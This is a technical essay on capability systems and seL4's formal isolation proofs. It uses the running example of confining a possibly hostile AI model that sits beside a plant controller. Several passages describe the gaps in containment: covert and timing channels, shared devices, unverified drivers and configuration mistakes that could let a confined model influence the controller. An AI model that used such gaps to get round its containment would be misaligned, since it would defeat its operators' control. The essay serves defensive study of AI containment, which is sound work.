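EROS, a capability operating system and a redesign of KeyKOS, addressed Lampson's confinement problem. The vendor supplied the code, and the customer supplied the references the program would use. A system component called a constructor combined the two and reported to the customer whether the program would start with any other way to affect the outside world.

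The constructor determines this by checking every reference the vendor built in. It accepts a reference that gives only read access, or one to another constructor whose products pass the same test. Any other reference is a possible leak, called a "hole", which the customer must authorise.

Ordinary read-only access is not enough for this test. If the plant's log folder contains a reference that allows writing to the controller's settings, a program with ordinary read access to the folder could fetch that reference and use it to change the settings. To prevent this, EROS has "weak" capabilities. Any capability that a program obtains through a weak one becomes read-only and weak itself, according to lecture notes from the University of New South Wales (2002).

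Shapiro and Weber (2000), in *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism*, modelled a broad class of capability systems that includes EROS. The model describes the objects, the references between them, and the operations that programs can perform. They proved that if a program passes the initial checks, then whatever it does, it can alter nothing outside itself except through references the customer authorised.

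This is close to what the plant's owner needs, because it limits what the model can change while letting it read widely. The owner could start the model with a weak capability for the log and one authorised hole, the score box. By the theorem, the model could then change things outside itself only through the score box.

Miller calls this the first formal proof of overt confinement in such systems. "Overt" means that the proof does not cover covert channels. The proof also concerns a model of the system's design, so a programming error in the EROS kernel could invalidate the guarantee in practice. A reading list from the Cambridge Computer Laboratory describes the result modestly, as a proof that EROS uses "a correct test of confinement".

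The method also works only if the customer starts the program. Miller compares a calculator in a box, which a buyer can see has no wires coming out, with a calculation service on the manufacturer's website, whose connections the buyer can't inspect. Likewise, if the plant sends its logs to an AI model on the vendor's servers, the owner's platform can limit what comes back, but it can't show what else the model can reach.

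### Permission and authority

Shapiro and Weber's theorem holds for any program behaviour, which makes it robust but also limits what it can show. Often the owner wants to rely on a small program, such as a filter, that deliberately restricts what others can do. Miller's distinction between permission, which covers direct access, and authority, which includes indirect effects, leads to several ways of estimating what the model can do:

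| What the owner works out | What it takes into account | Difficulty | If it finds no access to the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | The graph as it stands | Trivial | The model may still have indirect access |
| Topology-based bound on authority | The graph, assuming programs may do anything it permits | Easy | The model has no authority over the valve |
| Behaviour-based bound on authority | The graph and the code of some trusted programs | Varies | The same, provided the trusted programs work as expected |
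| Eventual authority | What every program will actually do | Intractable | The same |

The last three are nested: eventual authority ⊆ behaviour-based bound ⊆ topology-based bound. If the valve is outside either bound, it is also outside the model's eventual authority.

Miller and Shapiro's answer to Boebert depends on the difference between the two bounds. They connect two untrusted programs through a variable that can hold only whole numbers, giving one program a function that writes the variable and the other a function that reads it. From the graph alone, the functions might pass capabilities, or pass data backwards, but their few lines of code show that they pass only numbers, in one direction. The owner could link the controller to the model this way without understanding either program.

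Lists of permissions can be misleading. Suppose an engineer follows good practice and gives the model access to the sensors through a small forwarding program that the engineer can switch off later. A list of who may read the sensors will now include the forwarder but not the model. Miller concludes that analyzing permissions alone can become useless when people follow security best practices.

Behaviour-based bounds took longer to develop. In *Capability confinement by membranes* (2005), Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy noted that confinement can be hard to establish by analysing code before it runs. They proposed enforcing it at run time with a membrane, which wraps every reference that crosses a boundary. In Miller's version, the owner can disable all the wrappers together. Miller's definitions were informal, and Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues proposed formal ones for a small programming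 language in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

### The confused deputy

A program that lacks permission to do something can sometimes cause a program with that permission to do it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it recorded statistics and where the company also kept its billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing data.

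Every access check worked as designed. The compiler was a deputy for both the company and the user, and could not specify which of them it was opening the file for. With capabilities, the user would have to give the compiler a reference to the output file, and the user had no reference to the billing file. The compiler would use its own reference for statistics and the user's for debugging output. Miller and colleagues add that the compiler's programmers still have to keep track of what each reference is for. Vendors now apply the same analysis to AI agents, as in Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026).

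In the plant, the deputy might be a reporting service that saves the model's reports under any name the model supplies. If the service can also write to the controller's settings, the model can overwrite them by giving their name as the report's destination. Requiring the model to supply a reference to the destination instead of a name prevents this.

It does not solve the problem of the old scheduling program, which receives only a number from the model and then uses its own reference to the controller for the purpose its programmers intended.

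In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk published *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, which gave the first formal definition of a program's freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity. They proved that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different, but also that capabilities alone do not prevent every confused deputy attack. An owner who has removed all ambient authority from the plant therefore still has to examine each program that accepts data from the model and has power over the controller.

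### Proofs for programming languages

An operating system can separate whole programs, but components often share one program. Web pages, for example, combine JavaScript applications from several suppliers. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly set out to prove that such applications could not interfere with each other. Earlier languages had followed the object-capability rules, but nobody had connected those rules to a precise description of program execution in a way that allowed rigorous proofs about actual code.

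Maffeis and colleagues define the authority of a program *t* in a memory state *H*, written auth(*H*, *t*), as a set of reads and writes that includes everything *t* might do to the existing memory. One program can influence another if it may write to a location that the other may read. Suppose *t* runs and changes the memory from *H* to *K*. The language is authority safe if two conditions hold for every other program *u*:

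- If nothing *t* did could influence *u*, then auth(*K*, *u*) = auth(*H*, *u*).
- Otherwise, auth(*K*, *u*) ⊆ auth(*H*, *u*) ∪ auth(*H*, *t*) ∪ new, where "new" covers actions on memory that *t* created.

So *u* can gain authority only through contact with *t*, and can gain no more than *t* had or created. To isolate a series of applications in such a language, it is enough to check at the start that no application has the authority to write to a location that a later one may read, or to take any action from a list of forbidden ones. The first application then runs without influencing the others, so their authority stays the same. The same reasoning applies to each later application in turn.

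Maffeis and colleagues also proved that every language that meets their definition of capability safety is authority safe. They showed that a subset of JavaScript based on Google's Caja project is capability safe, and that a more expressive subset is authority safe even though it does not follow the object-capability model.

Their definition of influence counts only a write to something that another program reads. If the plant's controller sets the valve but never reads the setting back, a model that also writes to the valve does not count as influencing the controller. The owner therefore has to put writing to the valve on the list of forbidden actions. The proof assumes that the applications run one after another, so it does not cover a model and a controller that run at the same time.

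### Connections missing from the graph

All these arguments depend on the graph showing every way one program can affect another. Ambient authority breaks this assumption. Miller explains that Java does not qualify as an object-capability language partly because some names in a Java program always refer to particular system classes, and some of those classes provide authority that whoever loads the program can't withhold. An owner who starts an AI component in a language like this, without giving it any references, may still have given it access to files or the network. Miller discusses variants of several languages, including Joe-E for Java, that remove such access.

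Shared state that programs can alter causes similar trouble. Facebook let outside developers write applications in a restricted form of JavaScript. Maffeis and colleagues found that two of these applications could exchange data through one of the language's built-in functions, because both could reach it and change its properties. An application could also use the same kind of access to take control of the code meant to contain it. Maffeis and colleagues reported the problem to Facebook, and in their authority-safe subset they made the properties of built-in objects read-only. A complete graph would have included the built-in functions, but they are easy to overlook because every program has them.

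Even a carefully drawn graph may omit covert channels, which Miller excludes from the analysis. In the earlier shared-disk example, the AI model and the controller each hold references only to their own blocks, so the graph shows no path between them, even though the model can still fill the disk.

Better design can remove some of these channels. If the program that hands out disk blocks is an object in the graph, both parties hold references to it, and their connection is visible in the graph. The owner can then give each party a separate supply of blocks. The seL4 kernel uses capabilities to handle memory in much the same way. Heiser (2016) writes in lecture slides on security that access control can control storage channels, but that timing channels are outside the access control system.

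## 2009 to 2013: The seL4 proofs of isolation

Shapiro and Weber's confinement proof covered the design of EROS but not its code. Between 2009 and 2013, researchers at the University of New South Wales and NICTA, an Australian research centre, verified the C code of another capability kernel, seL4. They proved that the code isolates programs from one another, under a stated list of assumptions.

A kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where nothing protects the rest of the system from the kernel's mistakes. Conventional kernels include device drivers, file systems and network software, and can have millions of lines of code. A microkernel keeps only the functions that need privileged mode and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. seL4 provides threads, separate memory spaces, messages between programs, interrupt delivery and capabilities. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in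 *seL4* that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, which is small enough to verify as a whole.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) lists six system calls, which are the requests a program can make to the kernel. Five require a capability, and the sixth only gives up the processor. A program refers to a capability by its position in a container that the kernel protects.

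Even free memory is controlled through capabilities. A program that asks the kernel to create something, such as a new thread, has to supply the memory from its own share. The kernel therefore keeps its data about each program in memory which that program supplied, and no program can use up the space another one needs. Klein and colleagues found this division of memory essential for stating the isolation theorems.

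Programs can communicate by sharing a page of memory or by sending messages through objects called endpoints. On a synchronous endpoint, the sender waits until a receiver is ready. An asynchronous endpoint delivers a short notification without making the sender wait.

When the computer starts, the kernel gives all authority to one initial program, which hands out capabilities according to the owner's plan and then destroys itself. The isolation theorems apply from that moment.

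Suppose the plant's owner moves the controller, the AI model and the operator's console onto one computer running seL4, and lets them communicate only through shared pages:

| Program | May read and write | May only read |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Log page, valve and sensor registers | Command page |
| AI model | Score page | Log page |
| Operator's console | Command page | Score page |

### Functional correctness, 2009

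To prove that the kernel's code isolates these programs, researchers first had to establish what the code does. Klein and colleagues wrote an abstract specification in the logic of Isabelle/HOL, which describes what every system call does but not how it does it. The next level down was a more detailed specification, which a tool translated from a prototype written in Haskell, and the lowest level was the C code.

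Write execution(A, *s*, *w*) for the set of states that system A can reach from state *s* through a sequence *w* of events, such as system calls and interrupts. The code C refines the specification A if, for every *s* and *w*,

execution(C, *s*, *w*) ⊆ execution(A, *s*, *w*).

To prove this for sequences of any length, the team defined a relation between states of the code and states of the specification. They then showed that for every step the code can take, the specification allows a matching step, and the new states are still related.

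Most of the effort went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation has to preserve. Some are simple, such as the rule that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. Others justify shortcuts, such as the one the kernel takes before it reuses a block of memory. No references to the old contents can remain, but the kernel checks only one pointer. Invariants about how capabilities descend from one another show that this check is enough for the whole system.

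seL4's design made the proof easier. Device drivers run outside the kernel, and most system calls check all their arguments before they change anything. The kernel also ignores interrupts while it runs, except at a few points in its longest operations. Even so, the proof took about 25 person-years.

If its assumptions hold, the result implies that the kernel never crashes, that every system call finishes, and that no malformed request can subvert the kernel. It doesn't imply isolation, because a specification that let every program write anywhere could also have a correct implementation. But it made isolation easier to prove, because later proofs could work on the specification, which is much simpler than the code, and refinement would make many kinds of result hold for the C code too. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, estimate that working on the specification cut the effort for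 their information flow proof by a factor of about ten.

### Integrity and authority confinement, 2011

Sewell, Winwood and colleagues used this approach in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* to prove integrity, which limits what a running program can change, and authority confinement, which limits what authority it can acquire.

Both theorems refer to an access policy, a graph that the system's designer draws. The designer sorts every thread, memory page and kernel object into labelled groups, and arrows between the labels show which types of authority each group has over another. Read, Write, Send and Receive have their ordinary meanings. Reset is the authority to return an endpoint to its initial state, and Grant is the authority to send capabilities along with messages. The last type, Everything, covers any other power over a label, such as a capability for one of its threads. Later papers call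 it Control.

A single label can cover thousands of objects. Brecknell (2022), in *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems*, advises giving shared resources labels of their own. For the plant, that makes six labels, one for each program with its private memory and one for each shared page. The model has Read and Write authority over the score page, Read authority over the log page, and no authority over the controller, the console or the command page.

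The theorems require this graph to bound all the authority in the system. If rights(*s*) is the set of arrows needed to describe every authority present in kernel state *s*, the condition is

rights(*s*) ⊆ policy.

Working out rights(*s*) requires more than a list of capabilities. A thread waiting to finish sending a message still has the authority to send it, even if it no longer has the capability, because the kernel doesn't check again when the receiver is ready. The tables that map memory pages into a program's address space also confer authority, and so does the table that determines which program receives which interrupt. Sewell and colleagues' definition covers all of these, so an owner who relies on the theorem doesn't depend on an auditor remembering them.

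Some graphs can't serve as bounds because they contain a right that lets authority grow, the main one being Grant. Suppose the controller could send the model messages through an endpoint with the Grant right. A bug could then make the controller send the model the capability for the valve, as with the log that could carry references. Sewell and colleagues therefore require any two programs joined by a Grant connection to have Everything authority over each other, which in practice means putting them under one label.

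The rule applies in both directions, for different reasons. A sender with Grant gains power over the receiver because it can place a capability in the receiver's containers and later withdraw capabilities from them. In the other direction, the problem is bookkeeping. If the sender is already waiting when the receiver makes its call, the transfer happens during the receiver's turn, so the receiver appears to have created authority from nothing. Sewell and colleagues say a more complicated definition could relax the rule, but they knew of no system that needed this.

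The policy must also give the running program full authority over its own label, and must not give it Everything authority over any other. Write bounded(p, *s*) when policy p meets all these conditions in state *s*, and permitted(p, *s*, *s*′) when the policy authorises every difference between *s* and *s*′. If a kernel call by the running program takes the system from *s* to *s*′, the theorems are:

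- **Integrity:** if bounded(p, *s*), then permitted(p, *s*, *s*′).
- **Authority confinement:** if bounded(p, *s*), then bounded(p, *s*′).

Authority confinement guarantees that the condition for integrity still holds at the next call, so integrity holds throughout a run of any length. In the plant, whatever sequence of instructions and system calls the AI model attempts, it can change only its own memory and the score page. The owner can conclude this from the graph, without reading the model's code.

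The theorems apply to one running program at a time, so a system can include trusted programs that break the rules. Sewell and colleagues' example is a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks and must not let information pass between them. An entire untrusted Linux system routes the traffic. Whenever the user changes networks, a small manager program removes the router and starts a fresh one, which requires access to both networks. The theorems prove limits on what the router can do, but engineers have to verify the manager's code separately.

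The plant would need a similar manager if its owner wanted to load new versions of the model without restarting the computer. Brecknell explains that someone would then have to prove that the manager leaves a well-formed policy in place each time. In a system where no program has Control over another, one check of the initial state is enough.

The two proofs took four months and about 10 person-months. Two earlier attempts to show that seL4 follows the take-grant rules ran into difficulties because one seL4 call can combine several take-grant steps, and capabilities may move or disappear between them. The proofs avoided this problem by comparing each state with a fixed graph. The team found no behaviour that broke integrity and changed no code. They confirmed that a shortcut for calling a server gives the client so much authority that client and server must share a label, so the plant's owner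 could not use the shortcut between the controller and the model.

The integrity theorem doesn't restrict where new values come from when the controller makes a system call. If the kernel read the model's data to produce its reply, the model would influence the controller without writing to it. The team therefore turned to information flow.

### Information flow, 2013

Murray and colleagues completed that theorem in March 2013. Their threat model assumes that, once the system has started, all programs are malicious and work together. The attackers know the code and configuration of the whole system, including the kernel, but not the private contents of other partitions. Partitions in the information flow proof correspond to labels in the access policy.

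Simple rules derive the second policy from the access graph, so the designer doesn't have to write it. A partition's extent is the set of labels it can directly learn about. This includes its own label, any label it may read, and anything the kernel reads for it during a system call and reveals in the result. Partition A may send information to partition B, written A ⇝ B, if A has the authority to affect any label in B's extent.

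In the plant, the controller's extent consists of its own label, the log page and the command page. The model can't affect any of them, so the policy contains no direct flow from the model to the controller. It does contain these three flows:

Controller ⇝ Model, Model ⇝ Console, Console ⇝ Controller.

The controller's isolation from the model depends on how the designer assigns labels. If the designer had put the command page under the console's label and also let the model notify the console of each new score, the model could affect a label that the controller reads, and the rules would give Model ⇝ Controller. The theorem would still hold, but it would no longer show that the controller is protected from the model.

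The scheduler, the part of the kernel that selects which program runs next, has its own partition. It must influence every partition, so any partition that could influence the scheduler could pass information through it to all the others. The policy therefore allows information to flow from the scheduler to every partition P (Scheduler ⇝ P), but not from any other partition to the scheduler.

seL4's original scheduler didn't satisfy this. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*, the research group's project page, it leaked information through its decisions. It selected threads by priority, so a busy high-priority thread in the model could have determined when the controller ran. The team replaced it with one that gives partitions turns of fixed length in a fixed order, and uses priorities only among the threads within a partition.

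### Sources and nonleakage

Because the policy lets the model influence the controller through the console, the theorem has to track who could have influenced whom. Rushby's definition assigned each command to a party in advance. A kernel can't do that because a system call doesn't identify its caller, so the kernel has to look up which program is running. *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, therefore makes the calculation of influence depend on the system's state.

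Let run(*s*) be the partition running in state *s*. One step covers everything a partition does between one timer tick and the next, and the scheduler's work takes separate steps. The set sources(*n*, *s*, P) contains the partitions that may influence P over the next *n* steps:

sources(0, *s*, P) = {P}

sources(*n* + 1, *s*, P) = sources(*n*, *s*′, P), plus run(*s*) if run(*s*) ⇝ Q for some Q in sources(*n*, *s*′, P)

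Here *s*′ is the state after the first step. If several next states are possible, a partition must qualify in all of them. The easiest way to work out the set is backwards from the last step. Leaving out the scheduler, which always qualifies, the plant gives:

| Order in which the partitions run | Sources for the controller |
|---|---|
| Console, model, controller | Console, controller |
| Model, console, controller | Model, console, controller |

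In the first order, the model runs after the console, so nothing the model does can reach the controller by the end. In the second, the console could read the model's new score and act on it. Repeating either order makes the model a source, because the console eventually runs after the model.

Write same_P(*s*, *t*) when everything in P's extent is identical in states *s* and *t*. For the scheduler, it means that the same partition is running with the same number of ticks left. The theorem is a form of von Oheimb's nonleakage. For every partition P, every number of steps *n*, and every two reachable states *s* and *t*:

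if same_Scheduler(*s*, *t*), and same_Q(*s*, *t*) for every Q in sources(*n*, *s*, P), then same_P holds between any state *n* steps after *s* and any state *n* steps after *t*.

If two systems match in the scheduler and the extents of P's sources, they are still indistinguishable to P after *n* steps, however else they differ.

Murray and colleagues chose nonleakage over the purge definition because every partition may know the fixed schedule. A partition can work out how many turns the others have had, so seL4 could not satisfy the purge definition, which requires hiding whether they have acted.

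As with Rushby's conditions, the proof needs to examine only single steps. Let R be the partition running in *s*, and let *s*′ and *t*′ be any states one step after *s* and *t*. The unwinding condition is:

if same_P(*s*, *t*) and same_Scheduler(*s*, *t*), and also same_R(*s*, *t*) in the case where R ⇝ P, then same_P(*s*′, *t*′).

The contents of partition P after a step may depend only on the earlier contents of P and the scheduler, and on those of the running partition if the policy lets it send to P. Murray and colleagues proved this condition equivalent to nonleakage. Nelson and colleagues describe it as a combination of two of the weaker standard conditions, weak step consistency and step respect.

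The proof has two main cases. If the running partition may not send to P, the integrity theorem already shows that the step leaves P's extent unchanged, except when P is the scheduler, which needs a separate short argument. If the running partition may send to P, the proof has to show that the kernel reveals only what the policy allows. This second case took most of the work, and it includes a partition making calls on its own behalf. Murray and colleagues also had to show that the processor's registers and a page of memory, which pass from one partition to the next, contain nothing from the previous partition after a switch.

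The final theorem covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. Earlier projects had proved information flow properties of models of kernels. The closest proof was for INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial real-time operating system. Its developers used a careful informal argument to connect their hand-written model to the code, so an error in the code could still invalidate the result. They would also have to repeat that argument whenever the code changed.

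### What the theorem gives the plant's owner

The two theorems together support the controller claim, apart from the timing of the signals. To see why, compare two runs that start with the same controller contents and the same schedule. The model behaves differently in each, but the console leaves the same commands on the command page at every turn. Going through the possible steps shows that the controller's extent stays the same in both runs:

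- When the model runs, the unwinding condition applies with no requirement on the model's contents, because the policy has no flow from the model to the controller.
- When the controller or the scheduler runs, everything that may influence the result is the same in both runs.
- When the console runs, the integrity theorem shows that it changes nothing in the controller's extent except the command page, which is the same by assumption.

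The controller therefore computes the same signals in both runs. The proof doesn't cover the sensor readings, because it treats a program's behaviour as a function of its registers and the memory it can read. The owner has to ensure separately that the model can't alter the readings through a device it shares with the controller.

Nonleakage alone would permit the fault that Nelson and colleagues found in Komodo's specification, where one party can overwrite another's memory with zeros. seL4's integrity theorem rules this out, because a step by the model may not change the controller's extent at all. A buyer should therefore ask for both the integrity theorem and the later, more famous information flow theorem.

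As with any intransitive policy, someone still has to check the console's software separately. Confidentiality also depends on the configuration. The seL4 project notes that it holds between the scheduler's domains (partitions that take fixed turns), not between arbitrary threads. If an owner ran the model and the controller as two threads in one domain, the integrity theorem would still apply, but the information flow theorem would not.

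### The channels that the proof exposed

Murray and colleagues began with a kernel whose code the team had already proved correct, but still found several ways for information to cross between partitions. They dealt with all of these except the scheduler by restricting how an owner may configure the system or by changing the specification.

Object deletion could leak information between partitions, which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears, so a partition that deletes its own capability may be able to notice whether another partition still holds one. The remedy is to place an extra copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary in a container that no partition can reach, so that no partition can delete the last copy. Channels between partitions therefore have to stay in place for as long as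 the system runs.

The kernel doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's, so Murray and colleagues excluded interrupt delivery instead of rewriting it. Only the timer interrupt stays on, and drivers must poll their devices for events. Other high-assurance kernels commonly work this way, but it can delay the controller's response. If three partitions take turns of 10 milliseconds each, a pressure alarm may wait 20 milliseconds before the controller next runs.

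Synchronous messages carry information in both directions, since the sender learns when the receiver was ready. If the controller sent its log to the model this way, the model could leave the controller waiting by never receiving the message. The seL4 team expected this channel, and the rules for deriving the policy treat any synchronous endpoint as a two-way flow. An owner who wants one-way communication has to use shared pages or asynchronous notifications. Murray and colleagues had to prove that the sender of a notification sees the same result regardless of the endpoint's state or who is waiting on it, which was among the hardest parts of the proof.

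seL4's abstract specification left many choices open, and removing them took the most effort. Refinement can turn an open choice into a leak. In several places, the C code made the choice using kernel data that the specification didn't mention, and programs could see the outcome. The unwinding condition rules out every open choice whose outcome a partition can see, so the proof failed at each of these places until the team made the specification more precise. According to Trustworthy Systems, writing a separate deterministic specification by hand would have duplicated about 98% of the original. The team instead replaced the open choices with placeholders, which they could fill in to produce either the original specification or a deterministic one.

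The information flow work took 21 months and about 51 person-months of effort. Of those person-months, 2 went into the new scheduler, 23 into making the specification more deterministic and 26 into the security proofs. Klein and colleagues later gave lower figures, 40.7 person-months for information flow and 7.4 for integrity. Apart from one minor simplification, the scheduler was the only part of the C code that changed.

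### The assumptions of 2013

The theorem holds only if a system meets all of the following conditions. Later work has relaxed or replaced some of them on particular platforms.

| Assumption | What it requires in the plant |
|---|---|
| One processor | The model and the controller take turns and never run at the same time |
| Fixed partition schedule | The owner sets the turns in advance, and every partition may know them |
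| Only the timer interrupt | Drivers check their devices during their own turns |
| No direct memory access by devices | No network card or other device writes to memory without going through the processor |
| Static channels | Nobody removes a shared page or endpoint while the system runs |
| Correct initial configuration | The initial program hands out only the authority that the policy allows |
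| No communication through external devices | The model and the controller can't signal to each other through shared equipment |
| Correct compiler and linker | The machine code does what the C code means |
| Correct boot code and 450 lines of assembly code | The kernel starts in a valid state and handles the hardware properly |
| Correct hardware | The processor and memory behave as the formal model describes |

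Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. An engineer can confirm from the configuration that the system uses one processor and one interrupt. The rule against direct memory access may limit network speed, because fast network cards normally depend on such access.

The hardware assumption leaves a less obvious gap. The proof has to account for state the kernel reads if a partition can see the effect, but it may not cover state the kernel never touches. Murray and colleagues give the example of moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel neither reads nor clears. One partition could leave a value there for the next, and the proof might still succeed. Whoever ports the kernel to a new chip therefore has to compare the chip with the formal model, register by register.

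Klein and colleagues consider the integrity result firmer than the confidentiality result. If the integrity theorem shows that the AI model can't change part of the controller's memory, that memory stays unchanged as long as the assumptions hold. A claim that the controller learns nothing about the AI model also depends on the formal model including every piece of hardware state that could carry information.

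The formal model leaves out timing except for the sequence of timer ticks, which every partition may observe. Murray and colleagues say that timing channels through shared caches and devices certainly exist in seL4, and they describe another in the new scheduler. The kernel finishes a system call, or reaches one of its interruption points, before it responds to the timer, so a partition that makes a call near the end of its turn can run over into the next partition's turn. They mention possible remedies but leave the choice to whoever deploys the system, because it involves trading performance against leakage. Without a remedy, the AI model can delay the start of the controller's turn.

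## 2013 to 2026: From a proved kernel to a proved system

Installing seL4 would not by itself prove anything about the plant. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick considers how a newcomer who downloads seL4 might infer that they have a verified kernel, then that their system is isolated, and then that it has no bugs. Each inference can fail, because the developers have verified only some configurations of the kernel, isolation depends on how engineers design and start the system, and the proofs have assumptions and a limited scope.

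A verified kernel does not guarantee an isolated system, because the isolation theorems are conditional. The integrity theorem assumes a starting state in which an access policy already bounds each component's authority, and it limits what can happen from then on. If the initial program mistakenly gives the AI model write access to the command page, the kernel will enforce that arrangement as reliably as the intended one.

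### Setting up the system

Two parts of the seL4 project's proof stack help engineers meet the condition. The first is capDL, a language for describing which kernel objects a system contains and which program holds which capability. The plant's description would include a log page, a capability that lets the controller write to it, and another that lets the AI model only read it. The second is an initialiser, an ordinary program that receives all authority when the computer starts and creates the system specified in the capDL description. Where the developers have verified the initialiser, the running system provably conforms to the description.

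Call the description *d*, the policy *p* and the state after start-up *s*₀. The argument for the plant then has three steps:

1. By the initialiser's proof, *s*₀ matches *d*.
2. An engineer checks that *p* allows every right in *d*, or rights(*d*) ⊆ *p*, and that *p* meets the theorem's other conditions, such as having no Grant connection between the model and the controller.
3. The policy therefore bounds the authority in *s*₀. Authority confinement extends this to every later state, so the integrity theorem applies at every kernel call.

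The check in step 2 compares two finite lists, so a computer can do it. Confidentiality also requires the engineer to put the model and the controller in different scheduling domains.

None of this shows that the policy is the one the owner wanted. Suppose an engineer gives the model write access to the command page while debugging, and adds the matching arrow to the policy so that the check passes. All three steps still succeed, but the policy now lets the model command the controller. To catch this, someone who understands the plant has to read the policy.

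Few systems can use the whole argument. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists verified initialisation for only one configuration, on a 32-bit Arm board called the Sabre Lite. On every other platform, engineers have to establish step 1 by testing and review. By August 2026, Proofcraft, a company that seL4's verification leaders founded in 2021, had started the equivalent initialisation proof for 64-bit Arm (Proofcraft, 2026).

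No current proof on any platform covers the kernel's boot code, which runs before the initialiser. The seL4 team once proved an earlier version of that code correct, down to a precise executable specification.

### Microkit and the programs above the kernel

Working directly with capabilities is laborious, so many developers use Microkit, the seL4 Foundation's toolkit for systems with a static architecture, in which the programs and the channels between them are set at build time. This suits the isolation proofs, which assume that the channels don't change.

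Verification of Microkit was still under way in 2026. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes a gap between what researchers have proved about seL4 and what the author of a verified program needs to know. Earlier work had verified Microkit's main loop, which waits for a message and passes it to the program's own code. That proof assumed certain facts about seL4's system calls, each in the form of a Hoare triple:

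{P} call {Q}

A triple means that if P is true before the call, Q is true when the call returns. For the operator's console, P might be that a notification of a new score is waiting, and Q that the call returns this notification and leaves the console's other data unchanged. The seL4 reference manual describes such behaviour in English. The kernel's C code provably implements its formal specification, but nobody had proved that the specification satisfies the triples.

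Calls that wait are the hardest to verify. If no score is ready, the console's call puts the console to sleep and returns only after another program sends a notification. A proof has to combine the call that starts the wait, the call that ends it and everything the kernel does in between, which may include any number of unrelated system calls and interrupts. Sison found no earlier kernel verification that had attempted this for calls that wait on another process. By July 2026 the proofs were nearly complete for a few cases.

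The gap affects the console and any other program the owner trusts to handle the AI model's output correctly. A proof about the console's code would currently depend on unproved statements about the kernel. The gap doesn't weaken the model's isolation, because the isolation theorems hold however the model uses system calls.

Device-sharing programs need similar attention. The owner must ensure that the model can't alter sensor readings through a device it shares with the controller, because the seL4 theorems don't guarantee this. In LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, small programs called virtualisers share each device among the programs that use it and isolate those programs from each other. In a 2026 article on seL4's reliability, Heiser writes that most components in one LionsOS design have fewer than 500 lines of code, and that early work suggests automated tools could verify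 them. He expects verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027.

Some drivers are too complicated to rewrite, so LionsOS can run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. An IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device may access, stops the device from writing over other programs' data. The IOMMU addresses the assumption that no device writes to memory without going through the processor, but no verified configuration of seL4 covers the IOMMU. An owner who needs a fast network card must therefore verify its driver or rely on unproved kernel code to contain it.

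### The helicopter trials

The public experiment most like an attack on the plant's controller came from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) commissioned more secure software for several vehicles, including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers used seL4 to isolate programs on the helicopter's mission computer from one another.

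In the summer of 2015, DARPA gave a red team, a group of hired attackers, six weeks with the helicopter. The attackers started with access to one part of the onboard computer system and tried to reach the flight-control computer, but failed.

In a flight test that followed in February 2017, the helicopter flew itself, and the safety pilot on board didn't touch the controls. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick, supposedly plugged in during maintenance, attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

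The camera software was in much the same position as the plant's AI model. It ran on a computer connected to the controls, and its owner had to assume it was hostile. The trial was also much more informative because the attackers started inside the system. Otherwise, they might have spent six weeks trying to get past a radio link.

The trial tested more than the kernel. A mistake in the set-up, an unproved driver or a hardware fault could have let the attackers through without contradicting any theorem, so their failure is some evidence that those parts were sound too. But that evidence covers only what one team tried on one aircraft. "Safe operation" is also closer to what Rushby calls safe protection than to strict protection. An attack that delayed the flight controls by a millisecond would have broken the controller claim, but the helicopter might have kept flying without anyone noticing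 the delay.

Heiser reports that DARPA invited participants at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference to try to steal a drone protected by seL4, and that nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

### What the proofs cover in late 2026

An seL4 proof applies to a particular kernel configuration, meaning a choice of processor, board and features. The seL4 Foundation's list, updated with Proofcraft's later results, gives this coverage:

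| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Proved | Both proved |
| 32-bit Arm, one other board and two with virtual machines | Proved | Neither |
| 64-bit Arm, with virtual machines | Proved | Both proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved, except the fast path | Both proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Proved | Neither |
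| 32-bit Arm, mixed-criticality | Proved for the design, not the C code | Neither |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD (x86) | Proved, without the fast path | Neither |

The fast path is a separate, optimised piece of code for the most common messages between programs.

For 64-bit Arm, a very widely used architecture, Proofcraft announced proofs of functional correctness in April 2024, integrity on 29 April 2025 and confidentiality on 21 August 2026. RISC-V, an open processor design, had these proofs earlier. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* (2021), its confidentiality proof followed its integrity proof by about five months. RISC-V and the Sabre Lite also have proofs of binary correctness, which show that the compiled machine code does what the C code specifies, so the owner doesn't have to trust the compiler on those platforms.

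A small change in settings can take a system out of the table. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), the developers changed two default Arm settings to match those used in verification. Before then, accepting the defaults on some Arm systems produced a kernel that differed from the verified one. The source code includes a file for each verified configuration, and building from that file produces the exact C code that the proofs cover.

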